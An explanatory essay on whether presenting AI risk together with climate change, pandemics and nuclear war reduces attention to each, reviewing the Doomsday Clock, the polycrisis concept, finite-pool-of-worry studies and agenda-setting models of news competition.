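# How bundling many looming catastrophes together affects attention to any single one

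## Ways of bundling catastrophes and what each may change

Bundling means presenting, organising around or legislating on several catastrophes together instead of one at a time. A climate scientist with ten minutes to address a parliamentary committee can spend all ten on warming, or can describe it as one of four emergencies, along with pandemics, nuclear war and artificial intelligence. The wider talk may win over committee members who came in caring about pandemics, but it may also leave only two and a half minutes for each emergency. Researchers concerned with AI risk (the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI, including loss of human control over it) face the same choice, as does anyone else who warns of one danger.

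Psychologists and political scientists have studied this choice mostly in research on climate change. Their results may also apply to AI, but AI differs from climate change in how familiar it is and how soon people expect the harm.

### Five kinds of bundling

People bundle catastrophes in at least five ways, and there is little reason to expect all five to have the same effect.

The simplest way to bundle catastrophes is to list them. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), published by the organisation behind the annual Davos meeting, lists 33 risks, from inflation to biological weapons, and ranks them using a survey of more than 1,300 experts and leaders conducted in August and September 2025. Respondents ranked "geoeconomic confrontation" (states using trade and investment as weapons) first over the next two years and extreme weather first over the next ten. "Adverse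 outcomes of AI" ranked 30th over two years and 5th over ten, the largest rise of any risk between the two horizons. That category is much broader than AI risk as defined above, because it includes harm to labour markets and to society generally.

A comparison uses a threat that people already take seriously to convey the size of another. In *5 minutes to midnight* (2007), the directors of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists called the dangers of climate change "nearly as dire" as those of nuclear weapons. A one-sentence statement that many AI scientists signed in 2023 similarly compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

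Some writers go beyond listing threats and claim that one makes another worse, which can be false even if each threat is real. In *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' Science and Security Board warns that AI could help people design new pathogens. The board also expects AI to worsen disinformation, and so damage the public debate that societies need to deal with nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

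Legislators can also combine remedies in one policy. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed in 2022 as part of the annual defence bill, required federal officials to assess pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, abrupt climate change and emerging technologies together, and to plan for protecting civilians. Plans for the aftermath are fairly easy to combine, because people need food and shelter after any of these catastrophes. Preventive measures are harder to combine because they can conflict. In 2007 the Bulletin's directors pointed out that nuclear power could cut carbon emissions but also spread the materials for bombs, easing one of their two main threats while worsening the other.

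Lastly, organisations can merge, or a movement can take on a second cause. For example, peace activists and environmentalists in Vancouver started Greenpeace in the early 1970s to oppose an American nuclear test in Alaska, and its name combines the two causes. This kind of bundling pools members, money and staff time, and the public may never hear a message that mentions both causes.

### The Doomsday Clock

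The Doomsday Clock is probably the best-known bundle of catastrophes. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists first printed it on a cover in 1947, and for decades, according to the Bulletin's *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*, the hands moved towards or away from midnight as nuclear danger rose or fell. But the 1980 statement also cited "crises of resources" and a drift towards disaster in almost every area of social life. In 2007 the board formally widened the Clock to include climate change, the life sciences and other emerging technologies. AI was added under emerging technologies, with no clear entry date of its own, and by 2019 the Bulletin was naming it alongside synthetic biology and cyberwarfare. The 2020 statement added online information warfare as a "threat multiplier", something that makes the other dangers harder to handle.

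Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's president, defended the 2007 decision in an essay for Notre Dame's Kroc Institute (2023). In 1947, Bronson argued, nobody had to ask whether the Clock measured how close the world was to nuclear war or to self-destruction by any technology, because only nuclear technology could cause such destruction. By the early 2000s the two questions were no longer the same, and the board chose the wider one. Bronson conceded that the choice remains one of the organisation's most controversial, and that it confuses some people because a nuclear exchange could end civilisation in minutes, while climate change acts gradually, over decades.

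On 27 January 2026 the board moved the Clock from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever stood. The general reason it gave was a failure of leadership, with Russia, China, the United States and other countries growing more aggressive and nationalistic. The particular reasons filled several pages:

- three regional conflicts involving nuclear powers, and the approaching expiry of New START, the last major treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons;
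- atmospheric carbon dioxide at 150 percent of its preindustrial level, and government responses that the board called "profoundly destructive";
- the possible creation of "mirror life", synthetic cells built from mirror images of natural molecules, which might spread unchecked through ecosystems;
- AI in the design of pathogens, in armed forces and in disinformation.

The board added the rise of autocracy, which it saw as accelerating the other threats rather than as an existential threat in itself.

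The Clock combines all of this into one number, so a newspaper reader who learns that it has moved four seconds cannot tell how much of the move is due to nuclear weapons and how much to AI. A single answer suits Bronson's question of whether humanity is in greater danger than before, but someone deciding which danger to work on would need a separate assessment of each one.

### Polycrisis

A bundle of causally linked crises is called a polycrisis. The French thinkers Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern coined the term in the 1990s, arguing that the most vital problem of the day was the tangle of crises rather than any single one. Jean-Claude Juncker, as president of the European Commission, later applied it to Europe's simultaneous troubles over migration, finance and Brexit. *Welcome to the world of the polycrisis*, a newspaper column by the historian Adam Tooze (2022), brought the term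 to a wide readership, describing shocks that interact so that "the whole is worse than the sum of the parts". By January 2023 the term was widely discussed at Davos.

In 2024, Lawrence and colleagues tried to turn "polycrisis" into a research term. They define a global polycrisis as crises in several global systems, such as food, energy, climate and finance, that are causally entangled and significantly worsen humanity's prospects. The crises must act on one another, rather than merely coincide, so that their joint harm differs from the sum of the harms they would have done separately. Their main example is the interplay of the Covid-19 pandemic, the war in Ukraine and climate change. They conclude from the definition that people must address such crises as a whole.

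That conclusion is about how to manage crises and does not settle how to talk about them. Even when a food shortage and a war are closely linked, a campaigner may achieve more by talking only about the food shortage.

Critics call "polycrisis" a buzzword, and Lawrence and colleagues granted that it had been one so far. In *So you're worried about a polycrisis*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner accepts that a more connected world may be vulnerable to a more connected catastrophe, but doubts that the concept is useful. Drezner argues that much of what its proponents fear comes down to climate change, which is real "but not poly-anything", and that the feedbacks they assume between crises may not exist.

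In *More than a buzzword*, Delannoy, Leveugle and colleagues (2025) asked fifty experts to sort 33 statements about polycrisis by how far they agreed with them. The researchers found four distinct views of the concept, and holders of all four rejected the idea that it is merely a buzzword. This is weak evidence, since the researchers recruited people who had written about polycrisis, attended workshops on it or belonged to networks devoted to it. The groups' disagreement over what drives a polycrisis and how to respond is more informative. In the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *New study ahead of Davos* (2026), the researchers themselves warn that casual use could turn the word into a "catch-all cliché". Here, a speaker who says "polycrisis" counts as making a causal claim if they can name the mechanism by which one crisis worsens another, and otherwise as listing crises.

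### Four things a bundle may change

Arguments about whether bundling "works" tend to conflate four outcomes. Worry is the unpleasant feeling a person has about a threat, and researchers usually measure it by asking people how worried they are. Attention is the time, thought, talk or coverage a threat receives, whether or not it worries anyone. Policy support is willingness to back a particular measure and accept its costs. Action is what people and governments do about the threat.

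These can move in opposite directions. Bronson reports that any movement of the Clock's hands draws considerable international attention, and in the same essay describes the world's agreements on nuclear weapons and climate as "anemic". The 2026 statement opens with a similar complaint: the board had issued its warning a year earlier, and the major powers had since become more aggressive. If the Bulletin is right, the hands drew attention while governments went backwards. (Nobody measured either one, so this is testimony from an interested party and says nothing about whether the Clock helped or hurt.)

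People's worry about a problem can also change independently of their attention to it or their support for policies that address it. Suppose a woman who fears climate change spends a month reading only about a war her country has entered. She might report being as worried about the climate as before, though she has hardly thought about it. If the war also raised fuel prices, her support for a carbon tax could fall even while her worry about the climate rose. These cases are hypothetical, but they show why a survey question about worry can't be used to measure attention or how people would vote.

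The Global Risks Report measures none of the four directly. Its respondents judge how severe each risk would be, and the resulting ranking is closer to salience, meaning how high an issue stands among those that people think important at the moment. If AI climbs in the ranking, something else has to drop, even if nobody has become less concerned about anything. The same is true of the survey's question about which one risk is most likely to present a material global crisis in 2026, since each respondent can choose only one. Severity scores don't have this problem, because all 33 could rise together. Environmental risks fell on both measures, so their decline isn't just an effect of ranking. In the two-year outlook, extreme weather slipped from 2nd to 4th and pollution from 6th to 9th, and the severity score of every environmental risk fell as well. Yet in the ten-year outlook, extreme weather,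 biodiversity loss and critical change to Earth systems still took the top three places. The experts still seem concerned about environmental risks, but over a longer period. The survey cannot show whether wars and economic trouble caused the shift.

A risk's rank also depends heavily on how the question is worded. AI ranked 30th for severity over two years, but when respondents picked the single risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, 4 percent chose AI, which put it in the top ten.

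### Broad messages, demands and coalitions

"Broad" can also mean different things. A broad message covers many problems, a broad demand includes many remedies, and a broad coalition has many kinds of supporters. Each can occur without the others.

The Bulletin's 2007 statement paired a broad message with a fairly narrow demand. The directors wrote at length about warming, mentioned ways to cut emissions and urged "immediate attention" to the problem. But they asked the public to put nuclear weapons at the top of the agenda, and all ten steps they listed concern nuclear weapons, nuclear materials or nuclear power. In 2026 the board made a wider set of four recommendations, calling for arms control talks, measures against mirror life and AI-aided biological threats, American incentives for renewable energy, and talks on AI in armed forces, especially in nuclear command. Two of the four mention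 AI, both in connection with another threat on the list, and none deals with people losing control of AI itself. One statement cannot establish a pattern, but this one suggests that a bundle might include a cause but change its focus.

A broad coalition can make a single narrow demand. In the 1990s the International Campaign to Ban Landmines brought human rights groups, medical charities and veterans together behind one treaty. Its members did not have to agree about anything else, and nobody had to listen to speeches about every member's causes. Advice to "build a broad movement" therefore leaves open whether the movement's speeches and demands should also be broad.

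### The argument that bundling does harm

Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, complained in 2016 that the Clock's "grab bag of threats" can induce paralysis. A more general case against bundling rests on a shortage of room, and it needs four premises:

1. People and institutions have a limited capacity to deal with threats.
2. The threats in the bundle draw on the same capacity.
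3. Bundling does not enlarge that capacity.
4. Less attention to a threat means less effective action against it.

If all four premises hold, adding threats to a warning reduces effective action on the threat it would otherwise have covered alone. The argument fails if any premise is false, and each could be true in some settings but not others.

"Capacity" may mean several things. Psychologists have proposed a finite pool of worry and, separately, a finite pool of attention. A committee's time is a third kind of limit, and it can be counted in hours. Two threats may share one kind of capacity but not another. For example, pandemics and AI may compete for the same hour of a minister's day but draw on separate research budgets.

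How bundling affects attention to any one threat depends partly on whether it increases the total attention available. Suppose a warning about AI alone would get A minutes of a committee's time, while a bundled warning would get T minutes, of which AI receives a share s. AI loses attention from bundling only if s × T is less than A. If A is ten minutes and four threats share the time equally, the bundle must get more than forty minutes before AI gains. If the committee has only ten minutes whatever the subject, AI drops to two and a half, but a threat that would have got one minute alone also gets two and a half, and so gains from bundling.

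Different kinds of bundling challenge different premises of the argument. A merger of organisations might increase capacity by bringing in new members and donors. A causal account might let listeners take in two threats as a single story, so that the threats would not compete for attention as the argument supposes. A policy package might get measures against a neglected threat into law even if the threat received hardly any attention, so action would not depend on attention. A bare list does none of these things by itself, so the argument seems most plausible for bare lists.

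Threats compete for attention even when no one bundles them. Leaving pandemics and war out of a talk on AI does not remove them from the audience's minds or from the next day's newspapers. The alleged harm of bundling is therefore only the attention a threat loses beyond what it would have lost anyway.

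## The finite pool of worry

The finite pool of worry hypothesis is that people can worry only so much, so more worry about one threat leaves less for others. If this is true, a speaker who adds pandemics and nuclear war to a talk about AI may reduce how much the audience worries about AI. Researchers have tested the hypothesis mainly on climate change. The Covid-19 pandemic was an unusually good opportunity to test it because a frightening new threat arrived within weeks, and several teams had already surveyed people about climate change and could survey the same people again.

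### Origins of the hypothesis

The idea goes back to a 1991 study in which the psychologists Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer asked people whether they would rather have two events happen on the same day or on different days. People generally preferred to have two serious losses on different days. Linville and Fischer suggested that coping with a loss draws on mental and social resources that are limited but recover with time. However, the study measured preferences about timing, not worry, and a resource that recovers isn't quite a fixed pool.

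In 1997 the psychologist Elke Weber used a similar idea to explain why public concern about the environment rises and falls. *Lost in between crises* (Ekinci and Van Lange, 2023) describes a 2004 experiment in which Hansen, Marx and Weber tested the idea on farmers in Argentina. Some farmers saw a forecast of a very dry spring, and others saw climate information about past seasons. All then rated their worry about the climate and about other risks, such as political uncertainty. The farmers who saw the forecast worried more about the climate and less about the other risks. In both groups, farmers who worried more about politics worried less about the climate.

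That result is what a finite pool predicts, but with only 14 farmers, two or three unusual people could have produced it. In a much-cited 2006 article on why global warming "does not scare us (yet)", Weber argued that everyday concerns such as making a living leave less room for distant ones. Weber drew on earlier research and did not run a new test of the pool.

The recession that began in 2008 seemed to provide the missing evidence. Ekinci and Van Lange cite polls in which the share of Americans who called climate change a very serious problem fell from 47 percent in 2006 to 35 percent in 2009. *How to engage people with climate change in times of COVID-19* (Climate Policy, 2020) describes an analysis of more than 155,000 survey responses from 28 European countries between 2008 and 2017, in which rising unemployment could sharply lower concern about climate change in the short term. The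 researchers attributed this to the finite pool of worry. But American politicians may also have changed how they talked about the climate in those years, and voters may have followed them. Some people who had lost their jobs may have been as worried about the climate as before, but less willing to call it serious when the remedies cost money.

### A fixed sum and its rivals

In its strictest form, the hypothesis is a sum. If w₁, w₂ and so on are one person's worries about different threats, then

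w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = W,

where W never changes. A new worry of size x must therefore take exactly x away from the others.

Suppose Maria has 12 units of worry, with 5 on the climate, 4 on money and 3 on her parents' health. A pandemic begins and takes up 6 units. If her older worries shrink in proportion, each halves.

Maria's worries might instead be independent, in which case the pandemic adds 6 units to her total and leaves her other worries unchanged. Or worry might spread from one threat to another, which psychologists call affect generalisation. In a 1983 experiment, Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky found that people who had read an upsetting account of a death gave higher estimates of how many people die from other causes, including unrelated ones. The table shows what each model predicts for Maria. The last row assumes that the pandemic adds 1.5 units to each of her older worries.

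| | Climate | Money | Parents' health | Pandemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pandemic | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 12 |
| Fixed sum | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 6 | 12 |
| Independent worries | 5 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| Spreading worry | 6.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 6 | 22.5 |

A fixed total doesn't determine which worries shrink. Worry about the pandemic could take 5 units from Maria's worry about the climate and 1 from her worry about money, or it could leave her climate worry unchanged and take all 6 from her worries about money and her parents' health. A researcher who measured only her climate worry might see no change and wrongly conclude that her pool wasn't finite. Marasco, Romano and Sotis point out in *Interactions between concerns for the environment and other sources of concern* (2023) that a direct test would have to repeatedly measure people's worry about everything, which is hardly feasible.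 Most researchers instead test the weaker prediction that people who become more worried about one thing become less worried about another.

In a looser version of the hypothesis, W is a ceiling on worry, not a fixed total. If Maria can bear 20 units of worry and carries only 12, a pandemic that adds 6 displaces no other worry, though the next crisis might. This version is more plausible but harder to refute, because a defender can answer any study that finds no displacement by saying that people were still below their ceiling.

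To tell the models apart, researchers need to question the same people before and after a new threat appears, and have them rate each worry on its own scale instead of ranking them. They can then compare how much each person's worry about the new and old threats changed. If the pool of worry is finite, the people whose worry about the new threat grew most should also show the largest drop in worry about the old one. If worries are independent, the two changes should be unrelated. If worry spreads, the people most alarmed by the new threat should also have become more worried about the old one.

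A fall in average worry about one threat does not by itself show that another threat displaced it. If worry about the climate drops across a country during a pandemic, but by as much among people who hardly noticed the virus as among people who were terrified of it, something else probably caused the drop, such as a mild winter or a change in what politicians were saying.

A single survey isn't enough either, because some people worry more than others about everything. Suppose Tom is calm and has a pool of only 4 units, with 2 on the climate. The pandemic takes up 2 units and halves his climate worry to 1, just as it halved Maria's from 5 to 2.5. A researcher who surveyed them only during the pandemic would find that Maria worries more than Tom about both the virus and the climate, and might wrongly conclude that worry about one threat increases worry about the other.

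### Climate worry during the pandemic

In April 2019, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed 2,777 people in the UK about climate change. In June 2020, after three months of lockdown, 1,858 of them answered the same questions again. *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (2021) reports that three of the four measures of how serious people thought climate change was did not change significantly. The fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", fell by 0.10 points on a five-point scale, or 0.09 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). Belief that climate change is real and caused by humans rose by similarly tiny amounts.

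The researchers also asked whether Covid or climate change was the bigger threat to the future. For the UK, 43 percent chose Covid and 42 percent chose climate change. For the world as a whole, 33 percent chose Covid and 55 percent chose climate change.

This is good evidence that a very large new threat did not make people think climate change was less serious. It is weaker evidence about worry, because a person can judge a problem serious without feeling anything about it, and Evensen and colleagues call for measures based more on emotion. School strikes, Extinction Rebellion protests and wildfires in Australia between the two surveys could also have raised concern while Covid lowered it. The researchers doubted this, since only about 3 percent of respondents or their families had joined either set of protests, and people who had heard about the events did not change their views more than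 others. They suggested that climate change had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry since the 2008 recession.

A larger study, *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a 'finite pool of worry'* (Gregersen, Doran and colleagues, 2022), measured worry directly. It used a panel of 7,998 Norwegians who answered the question "How worried are you about climate change?" in January 2020, before the virus reached Norway, and again in January 2021. Average worry fell slightly, from 3.48 to 3.39 on a five-point scale. These averages cover everyone who answered in each year, including people who answered only once.

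Two other results from the study don't fit a finite pool, although the earlier result alone would look like mild support for one. Among the 2,065 panel members who had also rated how much they worried about catching the coronavirus or about a family member catching it, those who worried more had not lost more of their worry about the climate. And people born in 1980 or later showed no significant fall in climate worry, although they were about as worried about the virus as most older groups.

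Gregersen and colleagues asked about infection only once, so they could not measure how much that worry had grown. This matters less than it might, because hardly any Norwegians can have worried about catching the virus before it arrived. A more serious limitation is that Norway had relatively few cases and Norwegians were not very worried about infection, so there was little new worry to displace existing worries. The questions also left out other things people feared during the pandemic, such as losing a job.

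*Climate concern and policy acceptance before and after COVID-19* (Drews, Savin and colleagues, 2022) partly fills that gap. It surveyed the same 1,172 people in Spain before and after the first wave, which hit Spain much harder than Norway. Average concern about the climate fell there too, but it fell no further among people whose health or finances had suffered. Acceptance of most climate policies rose. The only sign of crowding out was that people who had become unemployed accepted some policies less, although losing a job had no detectable effect on concern.

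Elsewhere in Europe, average climate concern rose strongly between 2016 and 2021, with a slight further increase during the pandemic itself, according to *Climate change worry in the times of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Stefkovics, Ágoston and colleagues, 2024), which compared two large surveys covering 28 countries. People who were more afraid of Covid were also more worried about the climate. *Fear of COVID-19 reinforces climate change beliefs* (Stefkovics, 2022) found the same link in a survey from autumn 2020, most clearly among less educated people. Both papers conclude that fear of Covid reinforced concern about the climate, but the data can't support that conclusion, because Maria and Tom would have produced the same link with finite pools. The rise in average concern is harder to reconcile with a finite pool, although it began well before the pandemic.

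An experiment can avoid the problem of temperament by randomly assigning who thinks about the new threat. In May 2021, Ekinci and Van Lange had 402 British adults read either a text about the pandemic or one about the history of doors. The pandemic text made readers more anxious but did not change their environmental behaviour or intentions. A second experiment found no effect on willingness to help refugees. The researchers had chosen a sample large enough to give them an 80 percent chance of detecting a small effect. However, they measured what people did and intended to do about the climate, not how worried they were. A short text also probably adds little to the fear of people who have lived through a year of the pandemic.

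### A finite pool of attention

The most extensive test of the hypothesis, *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023), followed people in six cities, two each in China, Italy and the United States. It compared the finite pool of worry with a second hypothesis, the finite pool of attention, which holds that more attention to one threat leaves less for others, even if worry stays the same. As people worried more about Covid and paid more attention to it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it. The paper provides some of the best evidence against the original hypothesis, and was co-written by Weber, the person most closely associated with that hypothesis.

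The conference poster *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (2020) draws on about 15,000 survey responses collected between December 2019 and August 2020, a representative survey of about 5,000 Americans, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. It reports that when a person's worry about Covid increased, that person tended to be more worried about the climate as well. Comparing people with themselves over time avoids the problem that some people worry more than others by temperament, but it can't rule out that a bad month made someone gloomier about everything.

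The effects in the city surveys were small. According to the supplement to the 2020 preprint, also titled *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention*, when daily Covid cases rose, people reported thinking about the climate slightly less, worrying about it slightly more, and talking about it roughly as much as before. Climate worry rose about a sixth as much as worry about the economy, so it would be fairer to say that it held steady than that it grew.

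The American survey found a stronger relationship, but its strength varied by issue. After controlling for party, ideology, age and income, the researchers found that each extra point of worry about Covid went with 0.49 points more worry about the climate, but only 0.17 more about the economy and 0.07 more about immigration. If the only explanation were that some people worry more about everything, these figures should be closer together. Perhaps worry spreads more easily between threats that people see as similar, although Sisco and colleagues found that perceived similarity explained only part of the link. Or people who trust scientists may have taken warnings about both Covid and the climate seriously, which would produce the same pattern without worry spreading from one to the other.

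The fall in attention is easier to see on social media. Evensen and colleagues examined about 124 million tweets sent from the UK. Between March 2019 and February 2020, 0.145 percent of them contained the word "climate". From March to August 2020, that share fell by more than half, to 0.064 percent, while 1.5 percent of tweets mentioned "covid". In the same months, UK residents in the survey reported hardly any change in how serious they thought climate change was.

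In the six cities, social media attention to climate change and terrorism was lower in weeks when attention to Covid was higher, but attention to the economy and unemployment was higher. News coverage showed the same pattern. Covid was causing the economic trouble, so people who discussed one had reason to discuss the other. Obviously connected threats may therefore gain attention together, at the expense of threats that seem unrelated.

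People can stop tweeting about a threat without becoming any less afraid of it, but some researchers take tweets as evidence about worry. Smirnov and Hsieh found that people tweeted less about climate change as Covid cases rose, and Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, count this result as support for the hypothesis.

The emotional tone of tweets seems to be a better measure of worry than the number of tweets. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) analysed nearly 24 million climate tweets from 2018 to 2022, using three programs and word lists that score text for emotion. When Covid surged, climate tweets contained fewer expressions of fear and anxiety, even after the analysis controlled for news coverage, hurricanes, wildfires and the 2020 American election. The relationship was strongest in 2020 and weakened in each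 of the next two years.

That result does challenge the surveys, but a change in who was tweeting could explain it. Suppose frightened members of the public write 40 of every 100 climate tweets, and scientists, companies and campaign groups write the other 60 in a calmer tone. If a Covid surge leads the frightened public to switch half of their tweets to the virus, 20 fearful tweets remain out of 80, and the fearful share drops from 40 to 25 percent. Climate tweets would then sound calmer overall, even though nobody had become less worried. To rule this out, researchers would have to follow the same accounts over time and, ideally, survey their owners.

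Surveys have the opposite weakness. A question about climate change makes people think about climate change, so the survey may record a worry that had not crossed their minds for weeks. Surveys measure worry fairly well if "worry" means how bad someone feels when they consider a threat. But if it means how many hours they spend feeling bad, a fall in attention is also a fall in worry, and the two hypotheses are much more similar than they look. Some of the disagreement between the Twitter studies and the surveys probably comes from this difference in definition.

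### Wars and energy prices

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 provided another test, and the results conflict. The European Social Survey happened to be interviewing people in nine countries at the time. *The impact of Ukraine's war outbreak on green preferences in Europe* (D'Ecclesiis, Levi and Patriarca, 2025) compared people interviewed shortly before the invasion with people interviewed afterwards. The later group worried less about climate change, by about 0.1 standard deviations, and felt less close to parties with green programmes. With a difference in worry of that size, a randomly chosen person from the earlier group would be more worried than one from the later group about 53 times in 100. The two groups did not differ significantly in how personally responsible they felt for reducing climate change.

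Rising energy prices explained little of the fall in climate worry. Controlling for them reduced the invasion's estimated effect only from 0.088 to 0.083 standard deviations. Controlling for Google searches for "Ukraine", a rough measure of attention to the war, reduced it to 0.068. The move away from green parties was clearest among richer people, which would be odd if money troubles had caused it.

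This is probably the best evidence for displacement since the recession, because the timing of the invasion was close to random and the survey asked about worry itself. Still, D'Ecclesiis and colleagues compared different people before and after the invasion, and did not know how worried any of them were about the war. They also could not follow the effect past August 2022.

A second study, *Climate Change Worry before and during the Russo-Ukrainian War* (Stefkovics, 2025), used surveys from later in the year and found the reverse. It compared all 27 EU countries in January and autumn 2022. Fear of climate change had risen in 19 countries, stayed level in eight and fallen in none. The rise was slightly smaller in countries closer to the fighting, possibly because the war displaced some worry about the climate. The two studies may be consistent if the invasion reduced climate worry for a few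 months and the effect then wore off. The summer of 2022 was also Europe's hottest on record at the time, which could have raised fear of climate change regardless of the war.

Ukrainians whose lives the war had changed most were also the most likely to be highly worried about dangerous weather linked to climate change, though a finite pool of worry might suggest they would have the least worry to spare for it. In September and October 2023, Błaszczyk and Dyczek surveyed 2,014 Ukrainians by telephone, asking how far the war had changed their lives on a scale from 0 to 10. Just over half answered 10, and 56 percent of this group were highly worried about experiencing such weather in the next three years. The figure was 44 percent among people who answered 5 or lower and 40 percent among those in between, but the difference between these two groups was not significant after adjusting for age,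 sex and region.

So people living through severe disruption were not indifferent to the climate. But the researchers had no data from before the war, so they could not tell whether anyone's worry had changed. Someone who tends to answer 10 to a question about the war may also tend to choose "very worried" on the next question. Ukraine was also in a drought, and some respondents may have been thinking of environmental damage from the fighting, such as the flooding after the Kakhovka dam was destroyed.

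Energy prices may not have a consistent effect on environmental concern. Lab Manager reports on a study by Peisker that combined 25 Eurobarometer surveys (the EU's regular opinion polls) from 2009 to 2019 with regional data on prices, incomes and weather. Low inflation and relatively high incomes went with more concern about the environment, as we would expect if worry is finite. Rising energy prices lowered concern at first, but beyond a certain point it began to rise again. Perhaps people start to see expensive energy as part of the environmental problem.

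Marasco and colleagues tried to settle the matter with a mathematical model that ecologists use for predators and prey. They applied it to Eurobarometer answers from 31 countries between 2012 and 2019, and concluded that economic worries tend to reduce environmental worries, while environmental worries tend to increase economic ones. The idea is appealing because it would allow for both competition and spread between the same two worries.

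The evidence for a finite pool of worry has two problems. The Eurobarometer question asks people to name at most two important issues they are facing, so it measures salience rather than worry. Also, the model's estimate of whether other worries help or harm a given worry depends almost entirely on changes in that worry's own share of the answers, relative to people who said "other", "none" or "don't know", and hardly at all on which other worry is supposed to be responsible. The paper's results fit this reading. In the model, the economy pushes down the environment 60.6 percent of the time, the same figure as for all other worries combined. The model describes which issues were gaining and losing share, but it can't show that one issue caused another's share to change.

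The same caution applies to polls that rank threats as to the rankings in the Global Risks Report. Clean Energy Wire's *War, health and economic hardship top global concerns, climate slips* describes a survey of 40,000 people in 50 countries, in which 52 percent named war among their top three concerns and 31 percent named climate change. The gap between climate change and the leading concern had grown since 2022, but this need not mean that anyone worries less about the climate.

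### Consequences for the argument against bundling

The argument that bundling does harm depends on two assumptions, that people have a limited capacity to deal with threats and that the threats in a bundle draw on the same capacity. The first has not been established for worry. A person can presumably worry only so much, but no study has measured all of anyone's worries or found the limit.

The evidence for the second assumption is weaker. In Norway and Spain, researchers found no sign that the people most affected by a new threat had lost the most worry about the climate, and in the six-city study worry about the two threats tended to rise together. Some displacement remains possible. The fall in average concern after the invasion of Ukraine could be a case of it, and the recession may be another, since unemployment seems to lower concern about the climate more reliably than illness or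 war does. In the studies of the pandemic and the war that reported a size, the falls in average concern were about a tenth of a standard deviation or less.

All of these studies concern threats that arose on their own, rather than ones a speaker chose to bring up. Hearing a speaker mention pandemics in a talk about AI is a much milder experience than living through a pandemic. If months of lockdown barely altered people's concern about the climate, a few sentences about another danger are unlikely to exhaust an audience's capacity for worry. They could still do harm by taking up time that the speaker would have spent explaining AI.

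The evidence supports both assumptions much better for attention. People tweeted about the climate less than half as often once Covid arrived, and some reported thinking about it less. Anyone arguing against bundling should therefore base the argument on how little time people have to think about and discuss each problem, and would also have to explain why related subjects, such as Covid and unemployment, gained attention together.

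None of these studies asked about AI risk, so we can only infer whether their results for worry apply to it. If Evensen and colleagues are right that worry about the climate persisted through the pandemic because people had been familiar with the subject for years, worry about AI may be easier to displace, since most people have had much less time to form a settled view of it.

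## Competition between problems for news coverage and political time

News outlets and legislatures have room for only a limited number of problems at a time, even if people can worry about any number at once. *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* (Zhu, 1992) gives figures for American news at the time. An evening newscast lasted about 22 minutes without commercials, enough for 12 to 15 stories, and the front page of the New York Times had room for seven or eight. Legislatures have a limited number of sitting days, and a committee that spends an afternoon on one bill can't spend it on another. Anyone who wants coverage or a hearing for AI risk is therefore competing with people who want the same for other problems.

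### Carrying capacity

Early theories of how social problems become public issues described one problem at a time. *AIDS in the 1980s* (Rogers, Dearing and Chang, 1991) describes the "natural history" models, in which a problem gets into the news and moves fairly quickly through a series of stages until people solve it or lose interest.

In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk treat public attention as a scarce resource that promoters of different problems compete for in "public arenas" such as the news media. Each arena has room for a limited number of problems. Hilgartner and Bosk call this limit its "carrying capacity", the ecologists' term for the largest population an environment can support. How much attention a problem gets therefore depends on the problems it competes with as well as on how serious it is. A problem also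 has to stay dramatic to hold attention, so its promoters keep looking for new ways to define it. Because the arenas are linked, a problem that gets attention in one tends to get it in others.

Hudson's *Celebrity status* quotes Geels and Penna's summary of the resulting hierarchy. A few problems become celebrities, a larger number get some attention because professionals and activists keep them in public view, and most stay at the margins. If this is right, a marginal problem has more to gain than a celebrity problem when the two appear together.

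Hilgartner and Bosk also suggested that people deal first with problems that affect them personally and may then have little "surplus compassion." Their argument about arenas does not depend on this idea, which resembles the finite pool of worry.

### Zhu's zero-sum model

Agenda-setting is the influence of news coverage on which issues the public considers important. Zhu argued that it is a zero-sum process, in which a new issue can join the public agenda only at the expense of others, and wrote this as an equation. Let P be the percentage of people who name a particular issue as the country's most important problem, and M the number of news stories about it. Let Q₁, Q₂ and so on be the percentages who name each rival issue, and N₁, N₂ and so on the numbers of stories about those rivals. The change in P from one week to the next is then

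ΔP = b × (MQ₁ + MQ₂ + …) − c × (N₁P + N₂P + …),

where everything on the right is the previous week's value, and b and c measure how strongly people respond to coverage. The first bracket is recruitment, meaning people whom stories about the issue win over from its rivals. The second is defection, meaning people whom stories about the rivals draw away.

Suppose 30 percent of people name the budget deficit and 20 percent name a war, while the news carries 10 stories a week on the deficit and 40 on the war. Let b and c both be 0.005. In the first week the deficit gains 0.005 × 10 × 20 = 1 point and loses 0.005 × 40 × 30 = 6 points, so it drops to 25 percent and the war rises to 25. In the second week the deficit falls another 3.75 points. The shares stop changing when gains equal losses, at 10 percent for the deficit and 40 for the war, the same one-to-four ratio as the coverage. Doubling the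 number of stories on both issues would bring the public to the same split, only sooner.

Zhu tested the model on the deficit, the Gulf conflict and the recession over 48 weeks in 1990 and 1991, using national polls, the front page of the New York Times and the three main evening newscasts. News about the deficit shifted people's concern from the Gulf to the deficit, mostly around the government shutdown of October 1990. News about the Gulf shifted concern the other way after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and again as war approached. But more news about either issue increased concern about the recession. Zhu attributes this to reporters often speculating about damage to the economy when they covered the war and the deficit.

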